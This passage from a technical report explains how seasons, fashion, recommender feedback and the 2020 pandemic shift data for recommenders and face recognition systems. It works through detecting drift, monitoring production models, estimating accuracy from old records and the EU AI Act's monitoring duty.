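Amazon measured a larger effect in search ranking. *Seasonal Relevance in E-Commerce Search* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that seasonal features raised purchases by 2.20% in an A/B test on 784 million queries. Search results may offer more room for improvement than typing suggestions because they determine which products a shopper sees. According to a summary of the paper by the software company Coveo, in *The Top 10 Ecommerce Research Papers of 2021* (2021), 39% of queries were seasonal and led to 42% of purchases.

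Target's ranker also receives candidates from separate searches for seasonal, trending, new and regionally popular products. The ranker raised conversion by 2.85% compared with the company's earlier way of merging the lists. That figure is for the whole ranking model, so it is unclear how much the seasonal candidates contributed.

### Season or trend?

Some shops have, or choose to use, only a year of usable records. In *Improving Product Search with Season-Aware Query-Product Semantic Similarity*, Chen, Chen and colleagues used the past year's data to identify seasonal queries and products at Amazon. With only one year of data, a product that sells well every December can look identical to one whose popularity grew all year.

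The following hypothetical table shows two queries with the same first year. The figures are searches per 10,000.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either query, year one | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Seasonal query, year two | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Growing query, year two | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

After the first year, a quarterly version of Walmart's formula gives both queries a score of 40% for October to December and 10% for January to March. These scores are badly wrong for the growing query, because the system would rank it lower in January, just as it reached five times its level from a year earlier.

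More data from the same year wouldn't help, because it would still cover each season only once, and the model could fit any rise or fall as seasonal. Verma and colleagues suggest training on several years to distinguish new product launches from seasonal changes. But pooling the years doesn't fully solve the problem. Over both years, 120 of the growing query's 360 searches fall in the last quarter, so it scores 33% instead of the correct 25%.

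Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier solves the problem in this example. The growing query gained 40 every time, or 10 per quarter, and subtracting that growth leaves no seasonal pattern. A model can do the same if it has both a trend term and a seasonal term, as Koren's extended equation does. Real data are less regular, and if they cover only two years, one unusual year such as 2020 can distort every comparison.

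### Random splits and splits by date

Developers test a model on records they kept out of training, but their choice of records can hide the changes that will occur once the model is in use.

Suppose shoppers choose between narrow and wide trousers. From January to August, 80% of buyers choose narrow ones. Fashion changes in September, and from then on 80% choose wide ones. Sales are equal in every month. A developer tests two models, one that receives the date as an input and one that doesn't, and measures how often each correctly predicts a buyer's choice.

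| | Random split of the whole year | Training to August, test from September |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the date | 60% | 20% |
| Model with the date | 80% | 20% |

A random split puts purchases from every month in the training data. The model that uses the date can then learn from some September buyers what the others will choose, so it appears far better than the simpler model. In real use on 1 September, neither model has been trained on purchases that show a preference for wide trousers, and both fail equally. The random split therefore overstates accuracy and also favours the wrong model, because the date doesn't improve predictions until the new fashion appears in the training data.

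He and McAuley picked each user's test item at random from the user's history, so the training data covered every epoch. Their results show that taste changed and that the model could describe the change afterwards, but not how well it would have predicted the following year's fashion.

Splitting each user's history in time order is stricter but still lets future information into the training data. Many researchers use a leave-one-out split, training on all but each user's last action and testing on that one. If one user's last purchase was in March and another's was in November, the training data for the March prediction include other people's purchases from April to November. In the Netflix test, each user's test ratings also came after that user's training ratings, but the training data could include other users' later ratings.

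*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) identifies a single cut-off date for all users as the method closest to real use. *Time to Split* (2025) compared this method with leave-one-out and found that leave-one-out results agreed less well with realistic evaluation and could change which model ranked first. Researchers who compare recommenders using leave-one-out may therefore choose a worse one.

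The input features need a cut-off too. A count of clicks over the last seven days reveals part of the answer if it includes the day of the purchase the model has to predict. Gaydhani and colleagues trained their model on three weeks, tuned it on the fourth and tested it on the fifth, and their behavioural features used only data from before the week being predicted.

A split by date can reveal only the changes that happen between the training and test periods, so a test on five weeks in spring can't show how a recommender performs at Christmas. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) trains book recommenders on two years of data and tests them on the next two months, then moves both periods forward and repeats this from 2009 to 2017. Repeated tests let a developer see whether a model fails every December or failed only once.

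### When the recommender changes its own data

Later data depend on what the recommender showed people, but a split by date treats them as a record of what people wanted. Suppose 10% of visitors notice the tenth product on a page and 80% notice the first, and 5% of those who notice a certain lamp click on it. If the system moves the lamp from tenth to first place, the share of all visitors who click on it rises eightfold, from 0.5% to 4%, without any change in taste.

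A model that learns from total clicks would treat the lamp as a new favourite and keep it at the top. Dividing clicks by the number of people who saw the lamp removes most of this error. Target's weekly label adds up purchases, basket additions and clicks, and ignores views that led to none of these. Gaydhani and colleagues designed it to reflect the business a product brought in that week, so showing a product to more people can raise its label even if its appeal stays the same.

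Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of such cases. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that charges a risky borrower a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They measure a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

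D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises when model θ is in use. In ordinary machine learning, the data don't depend on the model, but here changing θ also changes the data that the developer must use to evaluate the model.

Their simplest example, a biased coin, can also describe film choices. Let X be 1 for people who liked an earlier crime series and −1 for people who didn't. The model predicts that a share 0.5 + θX of each group will watch a new one. The true share is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where μ is the taste people would have without the recommender and ε is the strength of the recommender's influence. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, repeated retraining gives the following results for people who liked the earlier series.

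| | Predicted share | Share who then watch |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 63.0% |
| After one retraining | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| After two | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| After many | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The recommender caused the entire rise in crime series viewing above 60%, since μ never changed. Someone who looked only at the viewing figures would think interest in crime series was growing and might call it concept drift.

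Retraining stops changing the model at θ = μ ÷ (1 − ε), which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. The model is then the best one for the data it produces. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = μ ÷ (1 − 2ε) = 0.25, where the model predicts that 75% will watch and 67.5% do. Although this prediction is too high, the error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 at the stable point. It is lower because the model has pushed the two groups further apart, which makes each person easier to predict. A lower error therefore does not prove that a recommender serves its users better.

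Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Without these conditions, it may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to a broad class of methods that update a model continually, and names recommenders as a natural case. Stability can also be a poor goal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the search for a stable model ends at the model with the highest performative risk.

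The theory leaves out seasons and fashion. It assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whether a company uses it in June or December. A real shop sees changes caused by its model and changes caused by seasons and fashion at the same time, and it needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### Did Netflix change its own ratings?

Koren examined possible causes of the jump in Netflix ratings in early 2004. Netflix may have become better at matching people with films, and its recommendations led to 60% of rentals. People in general may have started using the scale differently, for example because Netflix had changed the descriptions attached to the stars. Many new customers who rated more generously may also have joined.

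Koren ruled out the new customers as the explanation, because people who had joined before 2003 also gave higher ratings from early 2004. To compare the other two explanations, he split the predictions of timeSVD++ into the baseline and the part that measures how well a film suits a user. The suitability part rose steadily from early 2004, which is consistent with better matching of films to users. The baseline jumped once at the same time, so something else must also have shifted the scale.

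This is evidence that a recommender can change the data it learns from. It is weaker evidence that Netflix changed what people liked, because customers who received films that suited them better would give higher ratings even if their taste stayed the same. The early 2004 change also affected every customer at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

### An experiment that separates the two effects

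To separate the recommender's effect from outside change, a company needs a group of randomly chosen users whose recommendations don't depend on the model. They might see a random selection from the catalogue. These users experience the same seasons and fashions as other users, so any difference that develops between the two groups comes from the recommender.

Suppose crime series start at 10% of viewing in both groups. A year later they make up 13% in the random group and 18% in the main group. Outside change then accounts for 3 percentage points of the main group's 8-point rise, and the recommender accounts for the other 5.

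Those 5 points could still come from exposure alone, so the company could then test for a change in taste by showing both groups the same random selection for a few weeks. If both groups choose crime series equally often, the recommender changed only what people saw. If the main group still chooses them more often, its preferences, or at least its habits, have changed.

Long-running control groups are practical. KuaFu's developers kept 5% of users on the old profiles for ten months after everyone else had switched, so the 1.37% gain in sales doesn't depend on one season. But the control group also received personalised recommendations, so the test compares two versions of a recommender and can't show how recommendation itself affects people's choices.

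Even a properly random group isn't fully isolated, because its members talk to friends in the main group and see the same bestseller lists. If the recommender makes a series popular and the random group hears about it, part of the recommender's effect will look like outside change, and the experiment will underestimate that effect.

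## Detecting a change in a running system

A randomly chosen control group can help explain a change in behaviour, but a company first has to notice the change. It can monitor the model's inputs, its predictions, the outcomes and the business results. The earliest of these signals are the weakest evidence that the system has become less accurate.

| What the company watches | When it is known | What it can miss |
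|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as prices, search words or masks | At once | A new relation between inputs and outcomes |
| Predictions, such as purchase probabilities or similarity scores | At once | Any change that leaves the recorded inputs as they were |
| Outcomes, such as purchases or cancellations | Minutes to months later | What users would have done with items they never saw |
| Business results, such as sales or complaints | Hours to months later | Which of many possible causes is responsible |

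### Inputs

The usual way to watch inputs is to compare recent data with a reference sample, such as the training data, one feature at a time. The population stability index (PSI) does this for categories. If qⱼ is the share of category j in the reference data and pⱼ its share in the recent data, then

PSI = sum over all categories of (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

The index is zero when each share is the same in both samples, and it grows as the shares move apart. For a number such as a price, the developer first divides the values into ranges, often ten. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a common rule from credit scoring, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change.

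Suppose that a mask detector at a row of border gates finds masks in 2% of the reference images and 40% of recent ones.

| | Reference | Recent | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 2% | 40% | (0.40 − 0.02) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.02) = 1.14 |
| Unmasked | 98% | 60% | (0.60 − 0.98) × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.98) = 0.19 |
| Total | | | 1.32 |

The total is 1.32 before rounding, more than five times the limit for a substantial change. But the formula contains nothing about the recognition algorithm, so the index doesn't measure how much accuracy the gates have lost. At the error rates NIST measured for light-blue masks, the same rise in mask-wearing would increase false rejections from 0.4% to 1.2% with Deepglint's algorithm and from 2.8% to 31% with CTBC Bank's. If mask-wearing later fell from 40% back to 2%, the index would again be 1.32, even though both error rates would fall.

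The index can also stay low while errors rise. If mask-wearing rises from 2% to 8%, the index is 0.09, which counts as no substantial change, but CTBC Bank's algorithm would reject about 7% of genuine travellers, up from 2.8%.

The index also fails when a habit is entirely new. If the reference sample contains no masked faces, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. A developer can avoid this by assuming a tiny share, but the result then depends on the share chosen. With 40% of recent faces masked, an assumed share of 0.1% gives an index of 2.6, and 0.01% gives 3.5.

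A two-sample test asks whether chance alone could explain the difference between two sets of data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for numbers, without dividing them into ranges. Let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples at any x:

D = largest value of |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

With n values in one sample and m in the other, the test raises an alarm at the usual 5% level if

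D > 1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m))

For two samples of 1,000 baskets each, the limit is 0.061. If the share of baskets costing $30 or less rose from 40% to 48%, D would be at least 0.08 and the shop would get an alarm. At the 5% level, about 1 test in 20 raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Shopee's dataset has 206 features for users and items, so testing each one daily would produce about ten false alarms a day.

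Checking features separately can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of a shop's visitors are over 50 and half use a phone. If the phone users are mostly young one year and mostly over 50 the next, both shares are still half, but the mix of visitors has changed.

Detectors can miss a change even in a single feature. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to a dataset of US criminal defendants. A detector that checked one feature at a time missed a subtle change in the defendants' ages, although the model's false positive rate had risen. An alternative is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it does better than guessing, the data have changed, but Zafar and colleagues point out that this kind of detector doesn't identify which features are responsible.

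### Predictions

Predictions are also available immediately, and they combine the features in the way the model uses them. A large change in a feature the model hardly uses will barely affect the predictions, so monitoring them avoids some unnecessary alarms. A developer can apply the same index or test to predicted purchase rates or similarity scores.

Monitoring a model's predictions can't detect a change that its inputs don't reflect. In the gift-buyer example, the predicted purchase rate from the model without a gift field would stay at 2.6% through December while the real rate rose to 5.6%. If the inputs included separate delivery addresses, the predicted rate would rise, but not as far as the real rate.

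Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If a model gives each of 100 subscribers an 80% chance of leaving, the tool estimates that 80 will leave. Zafar and colleagues note that such estimates are reliable only for large samples and well-calibrated models, whose predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Concept drift breaks that match. If a new discount persuades half of those 80 to stay, the model's confidence doesn't change, so the estimate stays at 80 when only 40 leave.

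### Outcomes

Only outcomes show directly whether predictions were right. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), a standard algorithm, follows a model's error rate as the outcomes come in. After i predictions with an error rate of pᵢ, it calculates how much that rate would vary by chance:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) ÷ i)

The method stores the error rate and its spread from the moment when their sum was lowest, as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ. It then applies two rules:

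- warning if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 2 × sₘᵢₙ
- drift if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 3 × sₘᵢₙ

A developer can start collecting new training data at the warning and retrain when the method declares drift.

Suppose a model has made 10,000 predictions with a 5% error rate, and the rate then doubles to 10%. The method gives a warning after about 460 more predictions and declares drift after about 960. If the model had already made a million predictions, the method would need about 8,800 more to declare drift, because the old results dominate the running average. Detectors such as ADWIN avoid this delay by comparing recent results with older ones and dropping the older ones when the two differ.

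The error rate is a poor measure for rare outcomes. Only 0.2% of the rows in Shopee's data record a purchase, so a model that never predicted one would be wrong 0.2% of the time. Comparing the number of purchases a recommender predicts with the number that occur works better. In the shop without a gift field, the model would predict 260 purchases from 10,000 December visits, give or take about 16, but the shop would record 560 and notice the difference within a day.

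Other outcomes take far longer to observe. In the streaming service data that Leest and colleagues used, the model scores each subscription seven days before it expires, and a subscriber counts as lost after 30 days without a renewal. The outcome is therefore known 37 days after the prediction. Faster outcomes can reveal a change while it is still happening, as when the US grocery delivery company Instacart saw the accuracy of its stock predictions fall in 2020.

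Some predictions can't be checked because the outcome is never observed, or because someone acted on the prediction and may have changed the outcome. A shop doesn't learn whether a customer would have bought a product that the recommender left out. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) also mentions labels that disappear because of corrective action. If a streaming service offers a discount to subscribers who seem likely to leave, and they stay, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the discount worked.

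### Business results

The company ultimately cares about sales, returns and complaints, and these can reveal failures that the model's own measures miss. Naveed and colleagues give the example of a recommender whose offline accuracy stays stable while its users grow less satisfied.

Many things besides the model affect sales. In December, the shop that ranks batteries above boxed perfume may have its best month of the year because so many more visitors want to buy something. Its sales chart won't show that a better ranking would have sold more. If sales fall, the cause could be a competitor's discount or a late delivery. To measure what the model contributes, the company needs an A/B test or a control group.

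### False alarms from seasons and large samples

The more data a company has, the smaller the difference that counts as statistically significant. With 10 million baskets in each sample, the limit for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test falls from 0.061 to 0.0006. The test would then raise an alarm if the share of baskets costing $30 or less rose from 40.0% to 40.1%. The difference is probably real, but it is too small to justify retraining a model. Requiring a minimum change as well as statistical significance prevents such alarms.

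The PSI has the opposite weakness, in that it can give false alarms when samples are small. Its usual limits ignore sample size, although *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* cites work showing that the value chance alone can produce depends on both the sample size and the number of categories. By a common approximation, two samples of 200 records each, divided into ten categories, have an average PSI of 0.09 when nothing has changed, and about a third of such comparisons exceed 0.1. A shop that checks a rarely sold type of product every day could therefore get a false alarm every few days.

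Seasons cause alarms that are correct but from which the company learns nothing new. In the gift-buyer example, 11.5% of visitors enter a separate delivery address in an ordinary month and 44% do so in December. Comparing December with October gives an index of 0.58, a substantial change. If the previous December's figure was 43%, comparing the two Decembers gives 0.0004. The company can therefore avoid seasonal alarms by using the same period a year earlier as the reference.

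Comparing data with the same period a year earlier has limits. Easter and Ramadan move from year to year, so the developer has to match the holidays rather than the dates. A shop that has doubled its range or entered a new country no longer has a comparable previous year. And if the previous year was abnormal, a return to normal behaviour can look like a change. In spring 2021, a company that used spring 2020 as its reference would have compared its data with the first months of the pandemic.

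A test that finds no change also doesn't show that the model is working well. If a model was trained only on data from August to October, December data is new to it, even in an ordinary year. The company therefore needs to compare current data with last December's to find out whether the season is unusual, and with the training data to find out whether the model was trained on similar inputs.

The review by Naveed and colleagues lists separating real drift from seasonal change and noise as an open problem, along with excessive sensitivity at large scale. Mistakes do more harm when an alarm triggers a repair automatically. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) describes a system for a steel plant that retrains and redeploys its model automatically when the gap between reference and recent data exceeds a set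 limit. The system also scores the quality of the data. A shop copying the idea would need to do the same, because a broken tracking script could otherwise trigger retraining on its own faulty records.

### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

An alarm about the inputs leaves open how accurate the model is now. Importance weighting answers this using old records with known outcomes. Records of a kind that has become more common count for more, and the rest count for less:

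weight of a record = share of its kind in the recent data ÷ share in the old data

estimated error rate = total weight of the records the model got wrong ÷ total weight of all records

Suppose the border agency has 10,000 old comparisons of genuine travellers, 200 of them with masks. The algorithm wrongly rejected 10 of the masked travellers and 29 of the others, or 0.39% in total. Now 40% of travellers wear masks.

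| | Old comparisons | Weight of each | Wrong | Weight of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 200 | 0.40 ÷ 0.02 = 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Unmasked | 9,800 | 0.60 ÷ 0.98 = 0.61 | 29 | 18 |

The weights of all the records add up to 10,000, so the estimated error rate is 218 ÷ 10,000, or 2.2%. Unlike the PSI, this estimate measures accuracy, and the agency has it on the first day. It is imprecise, because ten old mistakes account for almost all of it. If chance had produced 6 or 14 such mistakes, the estimate would have been 1.4% or 3.0%. If the old records had included no masked faces, the agency could not have used this method to estimate the error rate for masked faces.

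When records have many features, a developer can't count each kind separately. Leest and colleagues instead trained a classifier to tell old records from new ones and derived the weights from its output. In their main experiments they also capped each weight at 5, so that a few records couldn't dominate the result. Such a cap can also distort the estimate. In the example above, it would reduce the estimate from 2.2% to 1.0%.

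Importance weighting assumes covariate shift in the recorded inputs, an assumption that a software fault can break. A failed join like the one described earlier makes active listeners look like people who have stopped listening, so importance weighting predicts that many of them will leave.

Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption. It pairs each new record with an old one, choosing the pairs to minimise the total distance between them, and assigns the old record's outcome to the new one. This works when a fault changes what the system records about people but not what they do. If listeners really have become less active, optimal transport pairs many of them with old records of active listeners and wrongly predicts that they will stay.

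Leest and colleagues tested both methods on data from a music streaming service. They simulated a change in behaviour by sampling more of the less active users, and a failed join by setting the activity features to zero in a random half of the rows. The methods estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who left with the share of actual leavers the model found. The table gives the average error of the estimates over 30 draws.

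| | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was right; otherwise, its estimate was worse than reporting the old F1 score. The 0.01 is a best case, because drawing more inactive users from the same data largely preserves the relation between activity and leaving. A real change in behaviour might alter that relation too.

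### Finding the cause before estimating the damage

An engineer should therefore find out what has changed before choosing a method. Besides failed joins, Leest and colleagues suggest logging the age of the stored activity figures, the delay in processing new events, and the version of the code that calculated each feature.

Their own method uses such logs to reproduce the present situation on old data. If the logs show that 30% of joins now fail, for example, the software does the following:

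1. It makes the join fail for 30% of the old records, filling the gaps in the same way as the live system.
2. It weights the old records so that features the fault didn't touch, such as the country, have the same distribution as in the recent data.
3. It runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known outcomes.
4. It repeats the test without the fault to estimate how much a repair would help.

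On the streaming data, the combined method's average error in estimating the F1 score was 0.07 to 0.08, depending on the type of fault. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.11, and importance weighting alone gave 0.10 to 0.17. In a test on loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better F1 estimate than the combined method.

A trial on 12 weeks of the streaming data illustrates how repair estimates can help engineers decide which faults to repair. The researchers introduced five faults, and a statistical test flagged the changes in the logs. In week 6, the join to the user profile table failed for a large share of users, but repairing it would have improved the model very little. A wrong translation of payment codes did more harm, so repairing the largest visible fault first would have been a poor choice. In week 12, replacing outdated activity figures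 with fresh ones would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have found fewer of the subscribers who left.

The method also missed the sharpest fall in the model's performance, which came in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled from the week before. The fall occurred even without the introduced faults, and the researchers don't know its cause. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changed that week, reweighting old records could not have revealed it. The change would have shown only in the outcomes, which arrived 37 days later.

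Real failures are likely to be messier than the faults in these experiments, which the researchers created and mostly assumed they had identified. When four faults occurred together and the method accounted for only some of them, its estimates got worse with each fault it left out.

### How well monitoring itself has been tested

Few monitoring methods have a published test in a running system. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic papers, websites and other sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool.

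| Evidence that the approach or tool works | Sources |
|---|---|
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| No formal evaluation | 45 |

Most of the 45 are monitoring tools' websites, which describe what each product does and who uses it. The count is evidence of how little outsiders can check, not that the tools fail, since companies may well have run tests they never published. The review also covers tools for chatbots and other text generators, which face different problems from a recommender.

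The review found much more support for raising alarms than for explaining them. Only two sources monitored concept drift directly, probably because doing so requires data on outcomes. Detection and alerting are mostly automated, but people still do most of the investigation. Finding the faulty component was the most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 sources. None of the sources covered a whole system, from the incoming data through the model and its servers to the business result, so a team may have to combine several tools to trace a fault through it.

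### What a face recognition system's records reveal

A face recognition gate produces four useful signals: rejections, similarity scores, failed captures and image-quality scores. All are available immediately.

The rejection rate is the simplest signal to monitor. Nearly everyone at a border gate is who they claim to be, so the share of rejected travellers is close to the FNMR. In the earlier example of 10,000 travellers a day, rejections rise from 30 to 218 when 40% of people wear masks. The daily count of 30 would typically vary by about 5 or 6 by chance, so the increase would be obvious within the first morning. The rate alone doesn't identify the cause, because low sun or a dirty lens could have a similar effect. Comparing gates helps distinguish masks, which affect all of them, from a dirty lens, which affects only one.

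A histogram of similarity scores can reveal a problem before any rejections occur. In the first webcam study, masks lowered MegaMatcher's genuine scores without raising its error rate. A histogram would have shown a second hump of scores moving towards the threshold, which an operator watching only rejections would have missed. The low end of the histogram matters most because the next false rejections will come from there.

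Faces without a template have no score, so a histogram of scores for CTBC Bank's algorithm would leave out most of its failures on masked faces. The operator has to count failed captures separately. If the camera never detects a face, the system may not record a failed capture. Comparing the number of photographs with an independent count, such as the number of passports scanned, would show how many are missing.

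Image-quality software estimates how useful a photograph will be for recognition, without comparing it with another picture. In *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality*, Fu, Kirchbuchner and Damer (2021) tested four such programs on the webcam pictures of the 48 volunteers described earlier: 1,440 without masks, 1,440 with real masks and 1,440 with drawn ones.

The programs score image quality in different ways. MagFace is a recognition network trained to give easily recognised faces longer embedding vectors, and it uses the vector's length as the quality score. SER-FIQ computes the embedding several times with random parts of the network switched off and gives a high score if the results agree. FaceQnet was trained on similarity scores between pictures and a good reference photograph, and rankIQ was trained to rank pictures by quality.

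| Mean quality score | No mask | Real mask | Drawn mask | Separation, no mask and real mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 28.92 | 23.85 | 24.24 | 5.21 |
| rankIQ | 46.46 | 23.54 | 26.12 | 2.08 |
| SER-FIQ | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.890 | 0.56 |
| FaceQnet | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The programs use different scales, so only the last column can be compared across them. It gives the squared difference between the mean scores of masked and unmasked faces, divided by the sum of the two variances. A higher number means the two groups' scores overlap less. All four programs gave masked faces lower scores on average, but by this measure MagFace separated the groups about ten times as clearly as FaceQnet. The choice of program therefore affects how soon an operator can notice a change.

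If mask-wearing rose from 2% to 40%, the average MagFace score over all travellers would fall from 28.8 to 26.9. With thousands of pictures a day, a fall of that size is easy to distinguish from random variation. It would not prove that masks were the cause, because strong reflections also lowered the score in some of the pictures.

An operator also cannot calculate an error rate from the fall in quality scores. MagFace's average score was only 0.4 points lower for real masks than for drawn ones, but ArcFace's equal error rate was more than twice as high. An algorithm that compares only the area around the eyes might stay accurate while the quality score dropped. An operator can use the scores to detect that the pictures have changed and to choose which ones to examine, but still needs comparisons of known people to measure the errors. The volunteers also photographed themselves at home,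 so the figures for a busy gate could differ.

### Why false matches stay hidden

None of these signals shows how often a system accepts the wrong person. A rejected traveller complains or goes to an officer, but an impostor whom the gate accepts has every reason to keep quiet. The system records the impostor's comparison as a score above the threshold, as it does for every other accepted traveller.

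False matches are also too rare to show up in daily figures. Suppose 1 in 10,000 travellers is an impostor, so a gate used by 10,000 travellers a day sees about one impostor a day. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, it would accept an impostor about once every 270 years. If masks in both photographs raised the FMR a hundredfold, the upper end of what NIST found for most algorithms, it would accept one about every three years, which is still too rare for daily records to reveal the change.

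An operator can measure the FMR by deliberately comparing pictures of different people. Comparing each of the day's 10,000 photographs with every other traveller's reference picture gives about 100 million such pairs. About 1,000 of these should score above a threshold set for 1 in 100,000, and a hundredfold increase in the FMR would raise that to about 100,000. The check is possible only if the operator is allowed to keep and compare the pictures. It also pairs strangers regardless of resemblance, so it underestimates the risk from an impostor who chooses a lookalike's passport.

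### The duty to monitor under EU law

The EU's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for some of these systems. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines post-market monitoring as a provider, usually the developer, collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 72 requires this for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, the list of these in Annex III includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by searching a database. It also includes software that infers emotions or sensitive characteristics from biometric data. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a phone unlock or a one-to-one passport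 check generally falls outside it. An online shop's recommender generally falls outside it too. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The monitoring duty depends on high-risk status, so it should also start to bind providers of these biometric systems on that date.

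## Pandemic demand and retraining on recent data

In spring 2020, shopping habits changed within days, but the models that companies used to predict them had been trained on weeks or months of earlier data. Few companies published measurements of how the change affected their models. The US grocery delivery company Instacart did, although for a model that was not a recommender.

### Instacart's availability model

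Instacart's workers pick customers' orders from the shelves of ordinary stores. The company doesn't own the stock, so it uses a model to predict whether a particular store has an item. Although the model doesn't predict what customers want, its predictions affect which products the app offers and when it suggests a replacement.

*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020, Fortune) reports that the accuracy of Instacart's predictions of whether a store had a product in stock fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March 2020. Customers had started to stockpile toilet paper, wipes, eggs and cheese. Products that pickers had nearly always found in a certain store were now often sold out, which is a clear case of concept drift.

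It isn't entirely clear what the 61% measures. Vanian describes it once as how many items pickers find and once as how often the model is correct. These can differ, because an app that hid every doubtful item would have a high rate of found items even if many of the hidden ones were in stock.

Instacart cut the model's training data from several weeks to at most ten days of records in which pickers marked items as found or not found. It also recalculated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. By early June the measure was back to about 85%, but stores may also have restocked by then, so the recovery can't be attributed entirely to these changes.

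Instacart had the advantage of learning outcomes quickly. A picker finds out within minutes whether an item is in stock, so even the newest records have reliable labels. A shop that has to wait days to see whether a customer buys something can't shorten its training window as easily.

### Other cases from spring 2020

*Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020, MIT Technology Review) used online search data to show how abruptly demand changed. In the week of 12 to 18 April, the ten most common searches on Amazon.com were all for masks, toilet paper, paper towels, hand sanitiser or disinfectant. According to Nozzle, a consultancy for Amazon sellers, such products had replaced phone cases, chargers and Lego among the top searches in several countries in less than a week at the end of February.

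This is evidence that people's searches changed, but it doesn't show how well Amazon's recommender performed. The article's only example of a failing recommender comes from an executive at Pactera Edge, a consultancy that helps companies with such problems. He described a large streaming company that had a sudden influx of subscribers, but didn't name it or give an error rate. He also described a sauce supplier in India whose stock-management system broke down when customers placed bulk orders.

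Nozzle's chief executive told Heaven that delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked an advert would buy. Ad-bidding software that doesn't take delivery time as an input would have the same problem as the shop without a gift field.

At the clothing company Stitch Fix, algorithms suggest clothes to human stylists, who choose what to send. The company's director of data science said that sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose by 350% in one quarter, and that stylists had to anticipate customers' taste because the algorithms had not caught up (Pressman, 2020, *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*).

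A large change in behaviour did not always degrade a model much. Featurespace, which makes software to detect card fraud, told Heaven that its models held up fairly well. Buying expensive things and spending in new places make a payment look suspicious, and people were doing less of both. Its engineers only had to adjust for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools.

*The Role of Bias in News Recommendation* (Kolb, Nalis and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper, compared recommenders trained on click records from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. The same type of recommender was trained separately on a week in November 2019 and a week in March 2020. The reader's actual choice was among the ten recommended articles in 27.7% of tests for the November week and 37.4% for the March week. Like other academic studies of the period, the paper did not measure the failure of an old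 model.

Prediction became easier in the first wave, probably because readers concentrated on fewer stories. Reading sessions rose by 59% while the number of articles in the data fell by 17%. But each model was trained and tested on the same week, so the result doesn't show how well the November model would have worked in March, when a company that had not yet retrained would still have been using a model like it.

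In *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021) looked for the customers of a major airline whose buying had changed most. They studied personalised pricing, and they too examined customers' behaviour rather than the loss from an outdated recommender. The claim that recommenders failed in spring 2020 is plausible, but it therefore rests mainly on statements by companies and consultants, which don't establish how large the failures were.

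### How many days of data to keep

When Instacart shortened its training window, it accepted less data to keep the data recent. In a hypothetical example of this tradeoff, a shop forecasts tomorrow's purchase rate for a product by averaging the rates from the last n days. Each day's recorded rate varies randomly around the true rate with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so one day's rate has a variance of 4 and the n-day average has a variance of 4/n.

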